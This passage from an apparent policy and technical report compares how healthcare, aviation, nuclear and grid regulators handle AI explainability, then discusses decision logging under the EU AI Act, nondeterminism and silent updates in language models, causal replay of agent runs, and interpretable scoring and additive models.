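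The evidence that regulators accept in place of an explanation can also be thin. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised clinical trials supported fewer than 2 percent of cleared devices. Developers can test software in other ways, and a trial is not always necessary. Still, failing the fourth criterion does not guarantee that anyone has measured a product's effect on patients.

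### The rise and fall of the model card

Separate federal rules cover the software that stores patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 percent of US hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified products.

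In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required makers of certified software to disclose information about the predictive tools they offered with it. People called the disclosure a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compares it to a nutrition label. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), makers had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and users had to be able to access a plain-language description on screen or through a link.

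For predictive tools, the card had 31 entries, which ONC called source attributes. The entries, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), included who had built and paid for the tool, whom it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools. A hospital could learn from a sepsis score's card that the developer had never tested the score on children, but a nurse could not use the card to find out why one patient's score had risen overnight.

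ONC proposed abolishing the cards in December 2025, less than a year after the deadline, as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says ONC's reasons included that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that removing them would fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

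A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards mattered to the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, and that busy clinicians had never been the main readers. Those staff could demand the information before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with the tool's performance. This reply is strong because ONC's evidence is not about those staff. But ONC had invited the misunderstanding about who the cards were for. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

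The argument that other rules will protect patients has two weaknesses. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA device review, some because of the fourth criterion. ONC also told clinicians in the same 2024 document that the disclosures could help them comply with the rule against discriminatory decision-support tools. Hospitals therefore keep that duty but lose information that could help them fulfill it.

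ONC did give way on other points. Its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal, but the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule did not keep the model card requirements. The government estimates that the whole rule, not just the removal of the cards, will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

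The duties to provide model cards and manage risks end on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 entries into their purchase contracts and to demand them again with every update. A large hospital network may have the bargaining power to get these terms, but a small rural hospital may not.

Developers that want to stay exempt from device regulation still have a reason to keep disclosing much of this information, because the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion include it. These recommendations cover intended use, data and validation results, among other things. The incentive is weaker than the old duty. It does not extend to who funded a tool or how the developer will monitor it, and it does not apply to predictive tools with purely administrative uses, such as forecasting missed appointments.

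### Aviation separates the engineer from the pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and oversees much of the aviation industry. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not the most autonomous systems. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

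One of EASA's two sets of explainability objectives covers development and post-operational explainability, which serves engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators. The company applying for approval should identify these groups, establish what each needs to know and choose methods that provide it. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits it was designed for, and record data for later analysis.

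Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. The applicant should decide which outputs need an explanation, present each explanation clearly and match its detail to the user's task. The applicant should also time explanations to suit the urgency of the situation and let users request more detail.

For example, a tool might advise a controller to turn an aircraft 20 degrees left. She has seconds to act, so she may need to see only the conflicting flight and the predicted distance between the two aircraft. If they later come too close, an investigator will also need the radar data the tool received, the model version and an analysis of why the tool recommended a left turn rather than a descent.

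The FDA reasons that a hurried professional cannot review the basis of a recommendation, so someone else must review the product in advance, whereas EASA requires advance approval in any case and treats urgency as a limit on how the explanation can be designed. EASA's approach suits aviation, where users train intensively on specific equipment and can learn how a tool behaves before they need it. Hospital staff rarely get comparable training in using a risk score.

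The 2024 guidance is not binding, although a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it. In November 2025, EASA began turning this work into formal rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in *NPA 2025-07*. The proposal includes "acceptable means of compliance", a standard instrument in European aviation law. A company that follows them can expect the authority to accept its work, but it may use another method if it shows that the method meets the same requirement.

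### Nuclear plants, control systems and the grid

Nuclear regulators place less weight on explanation. In September 2024, the US, British and Canadian regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a paper of shared principles that creates no new requirements. Under these principles, the care needed depends on the consequences of a failure and on how much autonomy the AI system has. The paper also recommends established safety engineering, which means designing the whole plant to limit the harm that one faulty component can do.

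This approach reduces the need to explain a neural network. If a conventional protection system shuts down the reactor whenever the temperature passes a fixed limit, the operator can argue that the plant is safe even if nobody can say why an AI controller let the temperature rise. The binding obligations come from national law and the plant's licence, which require the operator to justify the plant's safety to the regulator. An explanation of the model may strengthen the operator's case, but an operator without one can rely on barriers, tests and limits on what the AI system controls.

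In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document is advice for owners and operators of operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as pumping water at a waterworks. It treats poor explainability as a risk because staff may struggle to diagnose errors and recover from them, and it encourages operators to ask vendors where their products contain AI. It also advises keeping people responsible for safety decisions and warns strongly against leaving those decisions to language models.

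The binding rules for electricity concern the condition of the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. One requires transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the state of their system at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or generator failed. The standards in force in 2025 did not specifically require anyone to explain an AI system's output.

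Simulating each recommended switching action therefore lets an operator meet her main duty. It protects less against a tool that repeatedly recommends sound but slightly worse actions, because each one would pass the simulation. To find that pattern, engineers would need to compare many recommendations with the alternatives and investigate what the tool was responding to.

### How the sectors compare

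| Sector and source | Who should receive an explanation | When | What happens without one | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical software, fourth criterion | The health professional | Before she decides, with time to review it | The software is a device and normally needs evidence of safety and effectiveness | Statute binds; FDA guidance advises |
| US certified record software, model cards | Users, including hospital staff who select and monitor tools | Whenever they consult the card | The product can fall short of certification; no consequence from 28 December 2026 | Binding until that date |
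| European aviation, EASA | Engineers, authorities and investigators; separately, pilots and controllers | During development and after an incident; for users, at a time that suits the urgency | The applicant may struggle to obtain approval unless it can justify another approach | 2024 guidance advises; formal rules proposed in 2025 |
| Nuclear power, joint paper | Mainly the operator and regulator | Before use and throughout the system's life | The operator must justify safety by other means | Paper advises; national law and licences bind |
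| Industrial control systems, CISA and partners | Operators and maintenance staff | When they choose a system or diagnose an error | No direct legal penalty | Advice |
| North American grid, NERC | No specified recipient | No specified time | The operator must still assess and protect the grid | Reliability standards bind |

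## The case for records: tracing inputs, versions and outputs

The simplest way to meet these demands is to keep a good record of what an AI system did. On this view, accountability depends first on traceability. A hospital can trace any model today, however opaque, because it can store the model's inputs and outputs without understanding what happens in between. Crash investigators similarly rely heavily on flight recorders, even though these don't record why a pilot pulled the nose up.

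Other kinds of explanation also depend on records. To find out why a sepsis score reached 41, an engineer needs the readings the model received at 03:15, because the patient's chart may have changed since then. If the hospital did not store those readings, it may be impossible to explain the score later. Records can also protect patients who are not yet known to be affected. Once investigators know that one bad recommendation came from an outdated laboratory result, they can search the log for others with the same fault.

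Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* for keeping records of what AI agents do. These are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an order. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a system that takes seconds to answer. Existing software falls short of what is feasible. The researchers also found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects, which matters because a log on an insecure system is weak evidence.

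### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and not for a sepsis score, a medical language model or a grid tool. Logs for biometric identification must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

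*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) argues that a provider could log enough for all three purposes and still be unable to tell which document or tool determined a contested decision. The wording of the purposes supports this argument, since each concerns the system as a whole.

Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so, as Mahale points out, the general description of a system may be kept twenty times as long as the record of its decisions. Six months is short for medicine, where a missed tumour may be discovered years later. A hospital can avoid the problem by filing the log entry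 with the patient's treatment record, which German law, for example, requires doctors to keep for ten years.

Authorities can demand the logs that a provider controls. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The logging duty starts on the same postponed dates as Articles 11, 13 and 14. Mahale objects that the duty to investigate has applied since August 2026, before anyone has to keep the evidence. But like Article 86, that duty has little application until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect.

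### What the draft standards add

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to work out the details. The request requires them to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". As Mahale observes, this doesn't settle what to log, because Article 12 itself leaves that open.

The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). National standards bodies collected comments on it until 20 August 2026. Its detailed requirements are not public, but its table of contents lists the events to log: those that help people analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification, or are needed by providers and deployers for monitoring. The draft also covers storage, retention, protection and privacy, and it relies on a second standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for general rules on logging.

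The public draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the typical components of an entry: a timestamp, the source of the entry, the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Events that can trigger an entry include user requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human interventions.

The provider chooses which events to log based on risk and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. Logs need to connect related events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. These conditions let one standard cover both a thermostat and a surgical robot. They also mean a provider might not log when each laboratory sample was taken if it never considered outdated results a risk.

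### One recommendation, field by field

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which drug to start for a patient with high blood pressure. The table shows a log entry that would let an investigator reconstruct the case. The patient and values are invented, but several fields follow Mahale's specification for records that support replay.

| Field | What the entry contains | What it lets an investigator check |
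|---|---|---|
| Time and identity | 3 June, 14:06:12; codes for the request, doctor and patient | Whose case this was and what else happened around that time |
| Prompt | The doctor's question and the hospital's standing instructions to the model | Whether the question or a hidden instruction steered the answer |
| Patient data as retrieved | Blood pressure 164/98, measured that day; potassium 4.4 mmol/L, sampled on 11 January | Whether the data were correct, complete and current |
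| Documents consulted | Hospital guideline on hypertension, version 7, with the exact passages supplied | Whether the model received the right guidance |
| Model and software | The supplier's identifier for one fixed version; number format of the weights; serving software; processor type | Whether an update preceded the error, and what a replay must reproduce |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3; random seed 1187 | How much chance entered into the wording |
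| Tool calls | Drug interaction checker: the drugs sent, the reply "none found" and the time | Whether another program supplied a wrong answer |
| Output | The full text shown to the doctor, recommending 10 mg of lisinopril a day | What advice she received, including any warnings |
| Clinician's action | Opened the answer at 14:06:31; did not open the laboratory results; prescribed the drug unchanged at 14:08:02 | Whether and how she reviewed the advice |

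Two weeks later the patient arrives in an emergency department with dangerously high potassium, which lisinopril can cause. The investigator searches the laboratory system and finds a reading of 5.6 from 30 May, high enough that many doctors would choose another drug. The log entry shows that the model received the normal reading from January instead, which suggests a fault in the software that fetched the data. If the log had contained only the question and answer, the model would have appeared to be at fault.

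The entry works because it records the provenance of the data: where each item came from, when the system read it and what it contained at the time. A link to the guideline would not be enough, since someone may revise it in July. The hospital should therefore store either a copy of the text or a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that reveals any later change. A hash is useful only if the hospital also keeps the original text. Neither a copy nor a hash shows whether the model relied on a document it received, even if the model cites that document.

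*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording when people checked the system, how they corrected misunderstandings and who was responsible for the final decision. This is sound advice for hospitals but an ambitious reading of the law, because Article 12 expressly requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems. Without the last row of the table, an investigator could not tell whether the doctor had considered the potassium level or had accepted the answer without doing so. Even that row does not prove that she read the answer, only that she had it open for 91 seconds.

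*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agent developers also log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Software can store the text in which a model describes its plans, but showing that a retrieved document influenced a decision requires an experiment, because that is a causal claim.

### The entry for a grid tool

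A grid tool's log entry would contain the load on each line, the position of each switch, the model version and the recommended action. It would also include the result of the operator's simulation, her decision and confirmation that the equipment moved. The data raises only minor privacy concerns, but it could help an attacker.

Timing matters much more in infrastructure than in the clinic. If a power line fails within half a second of a switching action, and the clocks in the substation and the control room differ by a second, investigators cannot tell from the log which event came first. The ISO/IEC draft requires timestamps to be accurate enough for the type of event. It also allows systems to log streaming data at varying frequencies, for example more often during a cyberattack.

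The log must also show the state of the sensors. A failed sensor may keep sending its last value, so the log needs to record when each reading was measured and whether it was live, estimated or missing. With that information, engineers can feed the same numbers into a small network like the one from the grid study and expect the same recommendation.

### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

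Replaying a language model is harder. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally draws each from a set of probabilities. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice, and the seed fixes the random draws. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from a US AI company, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a model 1,000 times at that setting. The model returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

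The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

To save time, a server processes requests from several users in batches, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model selects, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. The answer a doctor receives can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Recording the seed does not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the random draws.

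The other requests in a batch can affect a model's actions as well as its wording. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that changing those requests altered the model's tool call in two of 188 test queries. In a hospital, such a change could lead the model to look up a different drug.

Servers also reuse stored calculations when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this practice on small open models, processing one request at a time at temperature zero. Without reuse, every repeated run matched exactly. For one model, reuse changed the text in 37.4 percent of multi-step tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82.5 percent after compression to four bits. On separate mathematics problems, individual answers changed between right and wrong, but the study detected no net change in accuracy. A log of requests does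 not show which calculations the server had stored, even though they can affect the output. The study recommends recording the serving software, its version, the number format and the cache settings.

Engineers can make a model give the same output whenever it receives the same input, but this can slow it down. When Thinking Machines Lab forced the model's additions into a fixed order, a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable output can slow down the whole batch and cut a server's throughput by 56 percent. Qi and colleagues instead fix the layout of the batch, so that other users' requests don't affect the one that must be repeatable. One version of their method added less than 1 percent to processing time compared with ordinary batching. It guarantees identical outputs only while the hardware, software and batch size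 stay the same, so a hospital running its own model could adopt it more easily than one that rents a model.

Records are still useful despite this variation. The log contains the answer the doctor saw, so nobody has to rerun the model to find it. To test a possible cause, an investigator can run the case 100 times and compare how often each recommendation appears.

### When the supplier changes the model

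A more serious problem is that the model named in the log may not be the one that ran. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to verify which model had answered a request.

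In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. A hospital that logged only the model name it requested would have an inaccurate record of which model it used, even if its own software worked correctly.

Some changes may never appear in a changelog. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 model services over more than four months. The researchers requested the probabilities of a single token from each service and looked for shifts. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. A hospital could run the same inexpensive test on its supplier's model and store the results with its logs. A shift would indicate that something had probably changed, but not what.

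Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. This is a better remedy because an investigator can check that she is testing exactly the same version. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the obstacle elsewhere is not fundamentally technical. Retirement is a separate difficulty, because a customer without the weights cannot replay a case once the model is shut down. Google, for example, shut down gemini-2.0-flash in June 2026 after three and a half months' notice. Hospitals that expect to investigate old cases therefore need a contract that preserves the version, or a copy of the model.

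### Long runs and private data

An AI agent may consult a patient's record, query three databases, ask another agent to check a dose and draft a prescription. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing audit methods assume one application and one transaction. Investigators of a run like this must combine logs from different agents and organisations, with timestamps from different clocks. The AI Act does not require anyone to hold the complete set, because providers and deployers need only keep the logs under their control. Mahale proposes either making one organisation responsible for the whole run or having every participant record a shared identifier and documenting who holds which part of the logs.

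Privacy law discourages complete logs. A complete log copies part of the medical record into a system that engineers and suppliers may be able to read. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Removing names helps, but a detailed medical history can still identify someone, and an investigator must be able to link each entry back to the patient.

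Hospitals can reduce the conflict by keeping the clinical data in the patient's record and storing only references and hashes in the log. The record system must then preserve old values when staff correct them. This protects data inside the hospital, but not copies that an outside model supplier keeps.

### Replaying the case with altered inputs

The log in the blood pressure case shows that the model received an old potassium reading, but not whether that reading affected the model's output. To check, the investigator can replay the case with the reading of 5.6 and everything else unchanged, which tests a counterfactual explanation.

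Suppose the model recommends lisinopril in 96 of 100 runs with the January reading and in three of 100 with the May reading. The outdated value almost certainly led to the recommendation, and repairing the retrieval software should prevent similar errors. If the model instead recommends lisinopril in 90 of the 100 runs with the May reading, the hospital has two faults, and the repair alone would not have protected the patient. The investigator can also remove the guideline or change the patient's age. She must run these tests on a copy of the system that cannot send real prescriptions.

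When an AI agent fails, an investigator may want to know which step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests a step by replacing it with a corrected version and rerunning everything after it. The step counts as responsible if at least one of several corrections turns the failure into a success. This identifies where a better action would have helped, which may not be where the error began. For example, a safety check at the final step could prevent a failure that began much earlier.

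*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead lets the same model choose the step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Mahale uses an artificial example to show how rerunning later steps can mislead. A retrieval step returns a value r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An action step then returns a value a, which matches r 90 percent of the time and is the opposite otherwise. The outcome is y = 0.5r + 0.5a. Two other steps, one before the retrieval and one after it, do nothing. In the recorded run, r and a were both 1, so y was 1.

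If an investigator reruns everything from the idle step before the retrieval, the retrieval also happens again at random and the average outcome falls to 0.5. The idle step then seems to have an effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval. Reusing the recorded random draws for the later steps corrects this, so the idle steps score zero and the retrieval still scores −0.5.

Even so, a step that scores zero may still have influenced the output. In one run in ten, the action reverses the retrieved value. Changing r then changes a in the opposite direction, so y stays at 0.5 and the retrieval scores zero. Mahale has not tested the method on a language model, but his advice to record how each random draw was generated is still useful. Engineers can do this without extra overhead if they plan for it, but nobody can recover the information afterwards, and Article 12 does not require this record.

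A more basic limit of replay appears if the model still recommends lisinopril after the investigator supplies the correct potassium level. The model may have misread the unit, overlooked a number in the middle of a long prompt or given the guideline too much weight. The investigator can test each possibility by rewriting the unit, moving the number or deleting the guideline. But she has to think of the possibility first, and a test that changes the recommendation for this patient does not show what the model will recommend for the next one.

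## The case for models that people can read directly

An investigator who replays a case has to guess which input to change, but if the model is simple enough to read, she can look up what each input contributed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use such intrinsically interpretable models rather than opaque models explained after the fact.

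Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, begins by noting that an opaque model is usually explained with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the simple model could make the decisions itself, and nobody would need the original. An imitation that cannot replace the original must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

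A model that reproduces another model's outputs may still misrepresent how they were produced. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

The argument is weaker against narrower explanations. A statement that a recommendation would have changed if a patient's potassium had been 5.6 instead of 4.4 can be exactly true, even though it could not replace the model. Rudin replies that such counterfactual explanations still do not help people combine a score with other information they have. For example, a nurse may know that a drug is causing a patient's fast pulse. If she can see how much the pulse added to his sepsis score, she can discount that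 amount.

### Scores that fit on a card

The simplest readable model is a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points. One such system, 2HELPS2B, estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures from any history of seizures and a recording of brain activity. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on 670 recordings.

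Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the points. Rudin gives a five-item example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Four items, which concern earlier arrests and being aged 18 to 24, add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 percent, 0 means 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 4 means 95.3 percent. Anyone reading the scorecard can see that a 20-year-old with no earlier arrests has a predicted risk of 50 percent because of age alone, and can object to it.

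To find the points b, the algorithm minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is item j for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was arrested again and −1 if not. The first part measures how badly the scores fit the n people in the data. The second adds a penalty λ for every item on the card, so a larger λ gives a shorter card. Each b must be a whole number from −10 to 10, which makes the problem much harder to solve than ordinary logistic regression. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression is easier but tends to give inaccurate scores. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand, while specialised software can solve problems of moderate size in minutes.

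### Reading a risk curve

A scoring system is crude when risk changes gradually. A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An additive model computes a separate function, f, of each input and adds up the results. Each f can take whatever shape fits the data, and a reader can see from its graph what any value of that input adds to the total. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line.

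*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. The model's curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50. It then rises slowly, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86. The difference between a 40-year-old and an 86-year-old is 0.62, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. If everything else about the two patients adds up to an average risk of 10 percent, the model puts their risks at roughly 8 and 14 percent.

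The curve also has features that a doctor might question. It jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. It jumps again at 86, possibly because doctors treat the very old differently, although the model's estimates are also less certain there. The apparent fall after 100 is probably due to chance, since the data include very few patients that old.

Caruana and colleagues also added terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. The software evaluated all 1,035 possible pairs and kept ten. One of the ten shows that among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, which is why reading a single curve can mislead.

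### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients could safely stay at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another program learned readable rules, including the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who survived only because hospitals had admitted them.

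The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. Engineers could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but the team rejected the networks because it had no way to find other patterns of this kind. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single coefficient that anyone could change.

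Two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had noticed neither of these effects. Doctors can delete the term for a condition like these, or redraw its curve, without retraining the rest of the model.

The case is strong evidence that readable models help people find errors in data, but spotting the asthma problem depended on doctors who already knew that asthma is dangerous. Nobody could say whether the jump at 86 was an error, because there was no clear medical reason to expect a jump there or to rule one out. Deleting the asthma term also doesn't show how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care, because the data include few asthma patients who went without it.

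### Accuracy on tables of data

The 1990s team gave up some accuracy for readability. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression reached 0.77.

Additive models can close much of this kind of gap. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the project's other pneumonia dataset and on a newer task, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. For the second task, they trained the models on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each.

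| Method | Form a person can read | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One coefficient per input | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | One curve per input | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Curves and heat maps | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | None | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | None | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat both opaque methods, but the table does not include neural networks. On this pneumonia dataset, the 1990s networks scored about 0.02 above logistic regression, which would put them level with the best additive model or slightly ahead.

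Wider comparisons, mostly outside medicine, give similar results. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model that includes interactions between pairs of variables on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. The researchers also removed whole regions of the training data from 40 datasets and tested the model on those regions. Its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. This could matter to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, although the gaps in the study were artificial.

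A poorly chosen readable model can still perform badly. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights all categories equally. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on three of the datasets. On a fourth, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974, but a single decision tree reached 0.932.

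*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. A model with terms only for single inputs and pairs of inputs cannot represent a danger that arises only when a patient takes three particular drugs together. Such a model would probably also work poorly in a grid switching tool, because the effect of a switching action depends on the state of many lines at once.

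Other infrastructure problems are better suited to readable models. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When data is limited, many different models usually achieve nearly the same accuracy, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists, but it is a reason to look for one.

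Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Under that rule, Epic would have had to publish this comparison when it replaced its logistic regression with a collection of trees. The weaker rule seems well justified for risk scores, where the comparison takes little work and the two kinds of model are often similarly accurate. Companies have little reason to publish the comparison voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for each prediction from a formula that fits on a card.

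### Images and named concepts

Readable models are harder to build for images. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing, since the same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next. The model must first turn pixels into features a person can name.

A concept bottleneck model predicts an outcome in two stages. A neural network first estimates how strongly each named concept on a fixed list is present, and a simple formula then predicts the outcome from those numbers alone. Suppose a network examines a chest X-ray and gives 0.9 for fluid around the lungs and 0.8 for an enlarged heart. The second stage might compute the log odds of heart failure as −3 + 2 × fluid + 3 × enlarged heart. The result is 1.2, or a probability of 77 percent. If a radiologist sees that the heart is of normal size, she can change 0.8 to 0, and the probability falls to 23 percent.

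To train such a model, people must label the concepts in the training images as well as the outcomes. The first stage remains an ordinary neural network, so the radiologist can check whether its estimate about the heart is right but not how it reached that estimate. The list of concepts may also be too short. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a strict bottleneck may discard information the task needs, which lowers accuracy.

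Another problem is leakage, where a concept's number includes information about something other than that concept. Rudin describes a network that had learned to recognise the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine, on the images. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word helps predict illness. In a concept bottleneck, the number for "enlarged heart" could rise slightly whenever that word appears, because this would improve the final prediction. The radiologist would see a plausible concept, and the formula would still correctly show how its number affected the result. Training the first stage separately, on the concept labels alone, removes this incentive but can make the final prediction less accurate.

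Another design compares parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network might match the bird's head and throat to those of a known clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities. Rudin says these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from, but gives no figures. The evidence that readable models lose no accuracy is therefore much weaker for images than for tables of data.

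### Language models readable by design

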